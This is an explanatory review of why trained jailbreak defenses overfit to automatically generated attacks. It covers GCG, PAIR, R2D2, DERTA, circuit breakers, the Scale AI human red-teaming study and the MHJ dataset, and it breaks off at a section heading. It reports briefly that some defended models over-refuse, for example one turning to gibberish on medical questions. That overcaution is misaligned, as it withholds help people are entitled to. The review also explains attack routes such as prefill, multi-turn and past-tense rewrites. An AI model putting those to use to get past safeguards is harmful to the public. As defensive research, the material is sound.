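# Why jailbreak defenses trained on automatically generated attacks fail against new ones

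## Trained defenses and what overfitting means for them

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Many defenses against jailbreaks rely on further training. Developers collect harmful examples and jailbreaks, usually generated by a program, and train a model on them, hoping it will also behave safely on jailbreaks nobody has collected.

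These defenses often do very well in the papers that introduce them but badly in later tests. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, report that human testers succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests against defenses that held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 defenses by tailoring their attacks to each one. Attack success rates for most of these defenses had originally been reported as near zero. A common explanation is overfitting, meaning that the defense fits the attacks in its training too closely. But people use that word for several different problems, which call for different tests and probably different remedies.

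Five kinds of trained defense matter here. Refusal fine-tuning trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. In adversarial training, developers produce attacks, often new ones as training proceeds, and train the model to behave safely on them. Activation-level defenses act on a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The best known of these defenses, circuit breakers, changes the activations on harmful content so that the model cannot continue. Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, so that a jailbreak could not elicit it. A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe without changing the chat model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, places these methods in several branches of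 its taxonomy. This section groups them because all five learn from examples that somebody has to supply.

### Where the attacks come from

Usually a program supplies them, in one of three ways.

Gradient search works on tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The standard method, GCG, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, then uses the model's gradients to replace tokens in the string with ones that make a harmful answer more likely. It needs access to the model's weights, and the strings it produces seldom read like natural language. Rewriting by a language model doesn't need that access. In PAIR, as *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) describes it, an attacker model revises its prompt over several rounds based on the target's replies. TAP does the same along a branching tree of drafts and drops the unpromising branches. Templates are simpler still, since a program only has to insert the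 harmful request into a ready-made text. Ordinary users wrote many of these texts and shared them online. *Safety Instincts* (2025), a defense paper, includes five such community templates among its 20 attacks.

Developers use automatically generated attacks because, unlike human testing, they are cheap and repeatable. Li and colleagues assigned up to three human attackers, with 30 minutes each, and up to two reviewers to each harmful request. They call the cost prohibitive for most researchers outside industry. The two attack-discovery runs in *AutoRISE* (2026) cost $115.85 together, took about 15 hours and needed no human annotation. Hong and colleagues point out that an automated attack on a locally run model can be replayed exactly if the seeds, settings, hardware and software stay the same. Human attackers can't repeat their work exactly, and their skill varies a great deal.

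Neither automated attacks nor human testers are better in every case. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG uses 256,000 queries to optimize a 20-token suffix (500 steps of 512 queries each). *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared solution times on a set of security challenges and found automation faster by a median of 12 minutes on one type and manual work faster by 13 minutes on another, though it notes that people automate only certain problems. Human testers often miss the unnatural strings that gradient search finds, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). Automated attacks are therefore worth using, but it is risky to build and test a defense on them alone.

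### Attack success rate and the generalization gap

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, human or automated, marks the result for each request as 1 (harmful) or 0, and the ASR is the average of the marks. The generalization gap is then a subtraction, in percentage points:

gap = ASR on new attacks − ASR on attacks like those in training

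A defense with an ASR of 4% on attacks like those in its training and 60% on new ones has a gap of 56 percentage points. A gap near zero means the defense does about as well on new attacks as on old ones. A defense that stops nothing also has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't show that a defense works.

The subtraction is only informative if both rates were measured the same way, and published rates often were not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the success rate depends on the number of tries. If one try at a request succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. One published comparison drew 392 answers per request for one attack and only one for its rival. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to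 Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. With 50 samples per request at a very random setting, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. If the old attacks get one try and the new attacks get fifty, a large gap can appear even when the defense has not overfitted.

Judge errors also distort measured success rates. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is, on average, α times the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, plus (1 − α) times the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50% for two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same arithmetic applies to two kinds of attack on one model, so judge error alone could produce a 14-point gap between them.

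A low success rate for the old attacks can also overstate a model's robustness, since the model sometimes answers safely because it failed to understand the request. Hong and colleagues found that, on the locally run models they tested, 20.3% of cases went from a harmful answer to a safe one after an attack rewrote the request, in part because the model could no longer follow it.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, directly measured a generalization gap in guard models, using accuracy instead of ASR. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from published datasets but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study, a drop of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points, but it started at only 56.2%. These figures need some care because the new prompts are few and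 follow styles that Young expected to work, and the dataset sizes in the paper do not add up to its stated total. Young also concedes that the drop does not show whether a model has memorized public prompts or is facing a new kind of prompt.

### Memorizing, shortcuts and adaptation

That last distinction comes from machine learning in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. A network that has memorized its training examples gets them right but fails on new examples from the same source. A network that has learned a shortcut also gets those new examples right, and fails only when the examples come from a systematically different source.

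Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. The training pictures gave it no way to distinguish the intended cue, shape, from position. More data of the same kind would not have helped, and the researchers observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities to learn such shortcuts.

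For a jailbreak defense, a shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a request harmful. Any attack family (a group of attacks produced by the same method) could provide one. Examples include the unreadable string that gradient search produces, the style of a particular rewriting model, and the stock sentences of a template.

Losing to an adaptive attack is different from overfitting. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defense, can beat even a defense that has learned no spurious patterns. A defense that stops 95% of attacks of every kind, old or new, has a generalization gap of zero. But an attacker with an independent 5% chance on each try has a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries, and one who learns something from each refusal should need fewer.

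Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" strictly, to mean only memorizing. Researchers on jailbreaks use the word more broadly. When Nasr and colleagues warn that static attack sets (fixed collections of attacks, made without knowledge of the defense under test) carry a high risk of overfitting, they mean any close fit to a narrow collection, including one that relies on shortcuts. The broad usage is reasonable and is the relevant one for these defenses. But losing to an attacker who adapts should not in itself count as overfitting, because that attacker may be exploiting a shortcut or may simply be stronger.

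### A toy example

Suppose developers train a safety classifier on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. One phrase appears in 950 of the attacks, because the program that wrote them tends to use it, and in 10 of the harmless prompts. A rule that labels prompts with the phrase as attacks and all others as harmless gets 950 attacks and 990 harmless prompts right, an accuracy of 97%. If other people then write new attacks and only 20% of these contain the phrase, the rule catches only that 20%.

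The table compares this rule with a classifier that has memorized its 1,000 training attacks word for word. The comparison assumes that no later attack exactly repeats one of them.

| Attacks in the test | Caught by memorizing | Caught by "marker means attack" |
|---|---|---|
| The training attacks | 100% | 95% |
| Fresh attacks from the same program | 0% | 95% |
| New attacks, 20% with the marker | 0% | 20% |
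| Attacks whose maker has learned to avoid the marker | 0% | 0% |

If every attack that the classifier misses succeeds, the ASR against the marker rule is 5% on attacks like those in training and 80% on the new ones, a gap of 75 points. This gap arises because the new attacks come from a different source, even if the attackers have never heard of the classifier. An attacker who knows about the marker and leaves it out raises the ASR from 80% to 100%, so adaptation adds 20 points.

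Testing on fresh attacks from the same program immediately exposes the memorizer but doesn't reveal the shortcut. Training on 10,000 more of these attacks would not fix the shortcut either, because about 9,500 of them would contain the marker. A real classifier combines many features, some of which are valid, so its failures will be less clear-cut than these.

### Training data, settings and benchmarks

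The toy classifier overfits through its training data. *DoubtProbe* (2026) argues that guard models and similar detectors, which it calls "distribution-fitted safeguards", may overfit to artifacts of the attacks their developers collected. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one public detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on an unseen pool. This drop is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because the unseen pool poses a somewhat different task.

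A defense can also overfit through its hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by developers rather than learned in training, such as a blocking threshold or the number of training steps. Even a defense with no training data can overfit this way. For example, a perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) sets the threshold for one such filter at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a single collection of harmful requests. *MoJE* (2024) tunes its jailbreak classifier on a slice of the same datasets that supply its training and test prompts, so the tuning favors whatever works on those attacks.

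Older work on other threats also tuned defenses against known attacks. *Pick your Poison* (2023), on defenses against poisoned training data, chose each defense's settings by searching for the lowest remaining ASR against one known attack, to simulate what defenders would do in practice. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), on image classifiers, had already acknowledged that the best settings for one attack may not be the best for another. One precaution is to report main results using settings that the search did not choose. *INSEP* (2026) searched over the settings of five defenses, including representation rerouting (RR), the training method behind circuit breakers. It scored the candidates with the same evaluation as its main results, but those results use default settings that did not come from the search.

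A defense can also overfit to the benchmark used to evaluate it, and this is the hardest kind of overfitting to see from outside. If a team tests ten designs on the same attacks and publishes the one with the lowest ASR, it has fitted its choice of design to the benchmark, even though no benchmark prompt entered the training data. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selects defense configurations by their performance on representative attacks, balanced against usefulness and memory use. This is sensible engineering, but a defense's score on the attacks used to select it will tend to overstate how well it works.

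A benchmark can be narrow even within one attack family. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran many variants of PAIR and another attack and found that the best single variant of each failed on requests where other variants succeeded. A defender who patches against the variant whose result was published may still be vulnerable on those requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited six defenses on six models and concluded that every safety claim is "silently conditioned on some specific attack family." Before human testing began, Li and colleagues tried to remove the most obvious cases of overfitting from their study by excluding defenses that developers had optimized against a particular attack.

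## Human red-teamers against four defended models

In August 2024, Li and colleagues published a study from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They asked experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to test four defenses that had done well against automated attacks by trying a set of harmful requests by hand.

Li and colleagues left out defenses optimized against one particular attack. A model that has only learned to resist GCG would probably fail against people because people don't type GCG strings. The four defenses in the study don't depend on any single algorithm, so memorizing one algorithm's output can't fully explain their failures. The defenses could still fit their training data too closely in a broader sense. Li and colleagues point out that refusal training often uses single-turn conversations, and that the developers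 of these defenses may not have considered attackers who take several turns.

### Requests, models and attackers

The requests came from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark that combines a list of harmful requests with a suite of automated attacks. Li and colleagues used 240 requests from its test set and left out the ones about copyright. Misinformation, illegal activity and cybercrime each accounted for just over 50 requests. Another 42 were about chemical and biological harm, 21 were about harassment and bullying, and 18 were about other harms.

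All four defenses start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. RR and latent adversarial training (LAT) work on the model's activations, while DERTA fine-tunes the model to refuse at later points in an answer as well as at the start. Like RR, CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, uses circuit breaking. Li and colleagues added no perplexity filter or guard model to any of them, so the results apply only to the trained models themselves.

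Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks from HarmBench at their default settings. GCG and AutoPrompt are gradient searches. They classify the other four, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and ZeroShot, as needing only the model's outputs. Li and colleagues also computed a combined rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

The red-teamers worked through a chat interface. They could not see the model's weights or output probabilities, edit its earlier replies, or write the beginning of its answer. They could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit and choose among three settings for temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

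Each request went through several hands:

1. One red-teamer had at most 30 minutes and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
2. After a partial success, a second red-teamer started from scratch without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked any attempt rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer started again and a second reviewer judged the result.
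4. OpenAI's GPT-4o, using HarmBench's grading instructions, made a final check. Li and colleagues discarded any jailbreak that it did not also judge harmful.

Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three frontier language models before those models were released, and at least six people attacked each defense. The results therefore show what professionals could do in about half an hour. An ordinary user might do much worse, and a determined attacker who spent a week on a single request might do better.

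### Success rates

The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0* |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0* |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0* |
| ZeroShot | 1.7 | 3.8 | 16.2 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8 | 0.0 | 34.2 | – |
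| AutoDAN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0* |

\* From the developers' own paper; not comparable with the human rate.

Human red-teamers had a higher success rate than the six automated attacks combined, by 43.4 percentage points on RR, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DERTA. On LAT, the automated attacks together succeeded on 24 of the 240 requests, and the red-teamers succeeded on 181. The gap is smallest on DERTA because the automated attacks had already succeeded on 164 requests, which left the red-teamers less room to improve.

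The study's headline claim is that human red-teamers succeed over 70% of the time while automated attacks have single-digit success rates. This fairly describes LAT and CYGNET, but not RR or DERTA. Humans broke RR on only about half the requests, and the study's automated attacks on DERTA had a success rate far above single digits. Across all four defenses, the human success rate averages 71%.

Li and colleagues did not have the red-teamers attack plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so we can't tell from their results how much protection any of these defenses added against people. The impressions red-teamers gave in an optional survey don't answer the question either. One found LAT only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while another called it definitely harder than most models.

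Several red-teamers also complained about over-refusal. One said RR broke down into gibberish on general medical questions once a sensitive word came up, and another would not want to use any of the models as a customer. These are anecdotes, but they matter for interpreting RR's lead. A model that answers fewer requests of every kind will also answer fewer harmful ones, so attack success rates alone can't distinguish over-refusal from better detection of harmful requests.

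### Why the ranking of defenses depends on the attacker

RR, LAT and DERTA rank in the same order under human attack as under the combined automated attacks, but the gaps between them are very different. Under automated attack, RR and LAT are four requests apart, and LAT has the lower attack success rate for three of the six individual attacks. Under human attack, they are 57 requests apart. The automated results would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between the two.

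CYGNET's developers reported a 0% success rate for the automated attacks in the table, which would put CYGNET ahead of RR. But the red-teamers broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests and RR on 51.7%. With 240 requests, chance could easily produce the five-point difference between CYGNET and LAT, but could hardly produce the 18.7-point difference between CYGNET and RR.

Part of the explanation is that both defenses stopped nearly all the automated attacks, so the few successes are little help in judging which defense is stronger. The defenses also have different weaknesses. In the survey, red-teamers described an approach that worked well against CYGNET but hardly at all against LAT, while the study found other approaches that worked on all four models. A ranking therefore depends on which approaches the test includes, and the automated test covered a narrow range with its six single-turn algorithms.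 The algorithms had particular trouble with the harassment and bullying requests, which people found easier.

Success rate and time to break can rank defenses differently. Human red-teamers failed far more often against RR than against LAT, but their successful attacks on RR were faster, averaging 13.9 minutes compared with 17.3 for LAT.

The CYGNET comparison needs extra caution because Li and colleagues ran no automated attacks on the model themselves. They accessed it through Gray Swan's API between 27 July and 7 August 2024. The developers had used the same part of HarmBench, but perhaps a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The difference between the developers' 0% and the human red-teamers' 70.4% should therefore not be treated as a generalization gap.

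In its public chat interface, CYGNET ends the conversation once it detects harmful content, but the API lets the user continue. The 70.4% counts only requests on which the red-teamers succeeded before the chat interface would have ended the conversation. They succeeded on another 17 requests only after that point, and including those would raise the rate to 77.5%. Li and colleagues chose the stricter count because it matches what someone using the chat interface could do.

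### Unequal conditions

Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated results in the table. The red-teamers had several turns, several temperatures and no limit on messages within their 30 minutes. They could also adapt to every reply, so some of the gap must come from a stronger attacker rather than from overfitting. Other differences favored the automated attacks. For example, GCG and AutoPrompt had access to the model's weights, which the red-teamers lacked.

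Grading also differed, but probably in a way that makes the gap look smaller. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the answers first, and a person then reviewed those it flagged. Li and colleagues checked 100 answers that GPT-4o had passed as harmless, and people agreed with all of them. However, GPT-4o often wrongly flagged answers that were incomplete, or harmful but unrelated to the request. For the human attacks, people approved the jailbreaks first, and GPT-4o then rejected between 5.7% and 11.6% of the approved ones, depending on the defense.

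The success rates of the individual automated attacks on RR, LAT and DERTA convert to a total of 464 successful requests, which is exactly the number of answers that GPT-4o flagged before the human review. If the published rates are the unreviewed ones, they are somewhat too high, and the gap between people and automated attacks is larger than the table shows.

The number of turns is the hardest difference to account for. Of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks, 91.6% took more than one turn. But the red-teamers had no reason to finish in one, so this figure doesn't measure how many of the same requests they could have broken with a single message. Li and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which red-teamers get only one turn. They also wanted a stronger automated comparison, but left out Crescendo, an attack that approaches its goal gradually over a conversation, because its code was not yet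 public.

Later work provides part of that comparison. *D-Judge* (2026) reports that five automated multi-turn attacks on HarmBench requests succeeded on average 45.6% of the time against plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 17.0% against its circuit-breaker version. The plain model was also vulnerable in *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where three automated multi-turn attacks had success rates from 25.0% to 58.5%.

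Against circuit breakers, six single-turn attacks had a combined success rate of 8.3%, a typical automated multi-turn attack had a rate of about 17%, and human red-teamers had a rate of 51.7%. These numbers come from different studies with different graders and budgets, so the differences between them are only approximate. Extra turns seem to explain some of the human advantage, with a good deal left for human skill and persistence to explain.

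Not all the evidence fits that reading. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes 20 automated Crescendo attacks per model on each of ten harmful goals. The success rates against the circuit-breaker model were only slightly below those against the original Llama. This suggests that taking several turns is enough to remove most of the defense's benefit, even without a human attacker. However, ten goals is a small sample, and the automatic graders' verdicts did not always match the paper's definition of a successful jailbreak. The average in *D-Judge* covers more attacks, so it probably deserves more weight.

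### The MHJ dataset

Li and colleagues collected the successful attacks into a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of about five prompts each. Each entry records the red-teamer's main tactic, the time taken, the model's temperature setting and a note explaining the red-teamer's choices. The dataset also includes material from a smaller experiment on biosecurity knowledge.

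The public version of the dataset contains the users' messages and the system messages but not the models' answers. Li and colleagues also removed many conversations about biological, chemical and computer security, and lawyers helped them check the rest against US export rules. The success rates in the table correspond to successful jailbreaks on 685 HarmBench requests, so at least 148 successful jailbreaks are missing from the published set. The developers of the tested defenses saw the findings and the data before release. Researchers have to apply for access, and according to Li and colleagues the license permits only non-commercial research.

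Because the models' answers are missing, anyone who replays an MHJ conversation has to let the new model write its own replies. The human messages stay as they were written in 2024, so an adaptive attack becomes a static one. If the new model refuses in the second turn, the third message may no longer make sense, but a live red-teamer would have noticed the refusal and tried something else.

MHJ includes only conversations that beat at least one hardened model and leaves out the failed attempts. A success rate on MHJ therefore measures something different from the rates in the table, which are the share of *requests* that people managed to break. A defense that does badly on MHJ is vulnerable to attacks that are two years old and were aimed at other models. A good score is harder to interpret, because nobody in the test was trying to get around that particular defense.

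### Later tests with MHJ

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replayed MHJ on four chat models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, running each conversation once in its original form and once condensed into a single message. The condensed versions succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the originals by up to 17.5 percentage points.

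Much of what makes these attacks work seems to survive without the back-and-forth, which complicates the idea that models fail because a conversation wears them down turn by turn. The red-teamers may still have needed the conversation to find an attack that worked, even if they could then deliver it in a single message. If a single message is enough, developers of single-turn defenses have less reason to hope that their methods only need longer training conversations.

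The percentages probably overstate how often the attacks succeeded. Ha and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cutoff they chose to match the labels of two safety experts. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had rejected answers that covered only part of a request. For one measure, Ha and colleagues also kept the best of three condensed versions of each conversation, giving the attack three tries instead of the one the original conversation had.

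In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran MHJ on five newer models as a comparison for their own, larger dataset. They dropped the single-turn entries and had both Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) and GPT-4o-mini grade every answer. The table shows the percentage of MHJ conversations that succeeded in one try and the percentage that succeeded at least once in ten tries.

| Model | One try, Llama Guard | One try, GPT-4o-mini | Ten tries, Llama Guard | Ten tries, GPT-4o-mini |
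|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.3 | 4.8 | 60.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7 | 16.8 | 71.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.8 | 51.2 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.1 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.2 | 70.1 | 55.7 | 82.9 |

With ten tries, at least half of these old conversations worked on each model except the DeepSeek one, under either judge's grading. The two judges' results otherwise agree very little. With a single try, Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable of the five models by Llama Guard's grading, while GPT-4.1 mini is the most vulnerable by GPT-4o-mini's.

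Song and colleagues compared the judges with human graders on a sample from their own dataset. On the DeepSeek model's answers, the GPT judge's labels matched the human graders' only 13.4% of the time, so the 4.8% in the table is almost certainly far too low. Llama Guard's labels matched on 77.2% of the same model's answers, but it also labeled 60% of the harmless ones as harmful. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the GPT judge's labels matched the graders' 91.3% of the time.

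The nine models in these two replays are ordinary chat models with whatever safety training their developers gave them, not specially hardened models like RR or LAT. Song and colleagues also tested two newer defenses designed for multi-turn attacks, but on their own dataset rather than MHJ. Their replay therefore shows that human jailbreaks from 2024 still worked on mainstream models released in 2025, but not whether newer trained defenses would resist them better than the original four. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, describes effective defenses against multi-turn jailbreaks as scarce.

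Researchers who build safety classifiers also draw on MHJ. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites it and several automated attacks to argue that a detector must read the whole conversation, because a harmful purpose can be spread across messages that each look harmless. *Defensive M2S* (2026), which trains guard models on shortened conversations, uses 195 conversations derived from MHJ, 102 of them attacks, for early validation and to compare variants of its method.

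Comparing variants on MHJ begins to fit the method to MHJ, which makes the dataset less useful as a test. Song and colleagues went further and included MHJ conversations in the starting data for their attack generator, so MHJ's style of attack would no longer be new to a defense trained on that generator's output. Li and colleagues themselves suggested that others train automated attackers on the data. As more such work is done, a low attack success rate on MHJ will become a less reliable guide to how a defense would do against a new group of people.

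## Adversarial training and refusal fine-tuning on generated jailbreaks

The most direct way to make a chat model refuse jailbreaks is to train it on them. Developers can fine-tune the model on a fixed set of attacks, or they can keep generating new attacks against the model as it changes. Generating new attacks stops the model from memorizing a fixed set but, as the toy classifier illustrates, does much less to stop it from relying on shortcuts.

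### The two objectives

Refusal fine-tuning uses a fixed set D of pairs, each consisting of a harmful prompt x and a refusal r. The prompt may be a plain request or a jailbreak. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

average over (x, r) in D of −log p_θ(r | x)

Here p_θ(r | x) is the probability that the model answers x with r. Developers usually mix in ordinary conversations so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The formula has no term for harm, so refusing based on any feature that separates the prompts in D from the ordinary conversations will reduce the loss, even if that feature is unrelated to why the model should refuse.

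Adversarial training replaces the fixed prompts with a search. It minimizes

average over harmful requests q of [ maximum over a in A of L(θ, a(q)) ]

A is the set of attacks the search can reach, a(q) is the request q after attack a has altered it, and the loss L is high when the model complies. The inner maximization finds the attack that works best against the current model, and the outer minimization changes the weights until that attack stops working. The search then starts again on the changed model, so memorizing the last round's attacks will not protect it. The model can keep resisting attacks from A if it relies on a feature they all share.

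Even a perfect solution to this problem guarantees nothing about attacks outside A. In practice, training does not guarantee robustness to every attack inside A either, because no search finds the true maximum and the model learns to withstand only the attacks that the search finds.

### The precedent in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into both limits before chat models existed. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to classify an image correctly after the worst change an attacker could make without altering any pixel by more than a small fixed amount. They searched for that change in many small steps. When they trained with a single-step attack instead and allowed larger changes, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of images it produced and had no robustness against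 the multi-step attack. Both attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, so training with the weaker search was enough to make the defense fail.

The choice of A matters too. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that defenses built for one type of image change offer no guarantee against other types and sometimes make a classifier more vulnerable to them.

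For images, researchers can define the set of attacks A precisely and argue about whether it is the right set. But nobody can list every way to phrase a harmful request, so developers of chat models let A be whatever their attack program produces. This limits the defense to the kinds of attack the program tends to produce.

### R2D2, trained against one gradient attack

The clearest example is Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*. It trains a model against GCG, the gradient search that appends a string of tokens to a request. GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single A100 GPU, which is too slow to repeat from scratch for every training batch. R2D2 gets around this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and continually improving them:

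1. It draws eight attacks from the pool and runs five more steps of GCG on each against the current model.
2. It updates the model's weights to resist the improved attacks.
3. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The update adds up three losses. Let t be the opening of a compliant answer, which GCG tries to make the model produce, and let s be a fixed refusal. The first two losses are then

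away loss = −log(1 − p_θ(t | x))

toward loss = −log p_θ(s | x)

The third loss is an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which preserves the model's usefulness. Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 updates on Mistral 7B, a small open model, in 16 hours on eight GPUs. Running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 draws would have taken about a week on the same machine.

The finished model, R2D2, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.9% against GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. GCG optimized its test strings against the finished model, so memorization of training strings can't explain the lower rate. R2D2 had learned something that also worked against new attacks from the same program.

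The R2D2 model's ASR on GCG was about 25 percentage points lower than that of either Llama 2 model, but both Llama 2 models had a lower ASR when averaged over all the attacks in the benchmark. R2D2 had a lower ASR on every attack than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without the adversarial training. But Mazeika and colleagues found less improvement on attacks that differ from GCG, such as Stochastic Few-Shot and two attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, PAIR and TAP. They suggested that robust training may need several diverse attacks.

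Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had more success against R2D2 with much simpler attacks. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with up to 20 rewrites per request. R2D2 complied with 98% of the requests according to a GPT-4 judge, and with 56% and 79% according to two other judges.

Subtracting 5.9% from any of these figures would exaggerate the generalization gap, because the tests used different requests and judges, and the tests with rewrites allowed 20 tries. If each of 20 independent tries had a 5.9% chance of success, at least one would work 70% of the time.

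In the same test, R2D2 complied with 23% of plain harmful requests, which contained no jailbreak, about four times its ASR on GCG. The two figures again come from different requests and judges, but if the comparison holds, adding a GCG string to a harmful request made the model *more* likely to refuse. We would expect this from a model that had learned to treat the string itself as the sign of an attack, much like the marker rule in the toy example.

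### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Both of R2D2's safety losses concern how an answer begins. Ordinary safety training has a similar bias. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that the training had its largest effect on the first few tokens of the answer.

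The objective for refusal fine-tuning may explain this. The loss is a sum over the tokens of the refusal, but some tokens are easier to predict than others. Once an answer has opened with an apology, even a model without safety training assigns fairly high probability to the rest of the refusal, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. The training answers are also refusals from beginning to end, so they include no examples of a model starting to give harmful help and then stopping.

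A model trained this way can be safe as long as it generates the opening words of its answer itself. If an attack gets it past those words, little of its training applies. A prefill attack exploits this directly by supplying the beginning of the answer. Many other jailbreaks probably exploit it indirectly by making a compliant opening more likely.

The model's activations may still indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The activations at this marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved the further into the answer the marker was placed. Activations at the answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. Refusal training seems to have tied the model's use of this information to the place where an answer normally starts.

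DERTA, one of the four defenses in the Scale AI study, tries to untie it. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced the method in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024). They made two changes to refusal fine-tuning. Some training answers begin with a piece of a harmful answer, of random length, and then switch to a refusal, so the model practices breaking off. The other change trains the model to begin a refusal at every position of a harmful answer. If h is a harmful answer of n tokens and s₁ is the first token of a refusal, the added loss is

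sum over t from 1 to n of −log p_θ(s₁ | x, first t − 1 tokens of h)

Where refusal fine-tuning gives the model one chance per example to learn when to start refusing, DERTA gives it n.

Human red-teamers nevertheless broke DERTA on 87.9% of requests. They could not write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, so the study did not test prefill attacks, where DERTA should help most. DERTA should also have helped whenever the model began a harmful answer on its own, but evidently that was not enough. One likely reason is that DERTA trains the model to refuse at different points in an answer, but not to refuse a wider range of requests. A jailbreak that makes the whole exchange look harmless can therefore prevent a refusal partway through the answer as well as at the start.

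More recent training methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. On 200 unsafe answers, staged training suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as DPO did. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the trained models resisted prefill attacks better. However, the 200 answers came from a test set that resembles the training data, so the measurement shows a deeper effect on familiar kinds of answer but does not test unfamiliar kinds of attack.

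### Refusals that all begin the same way

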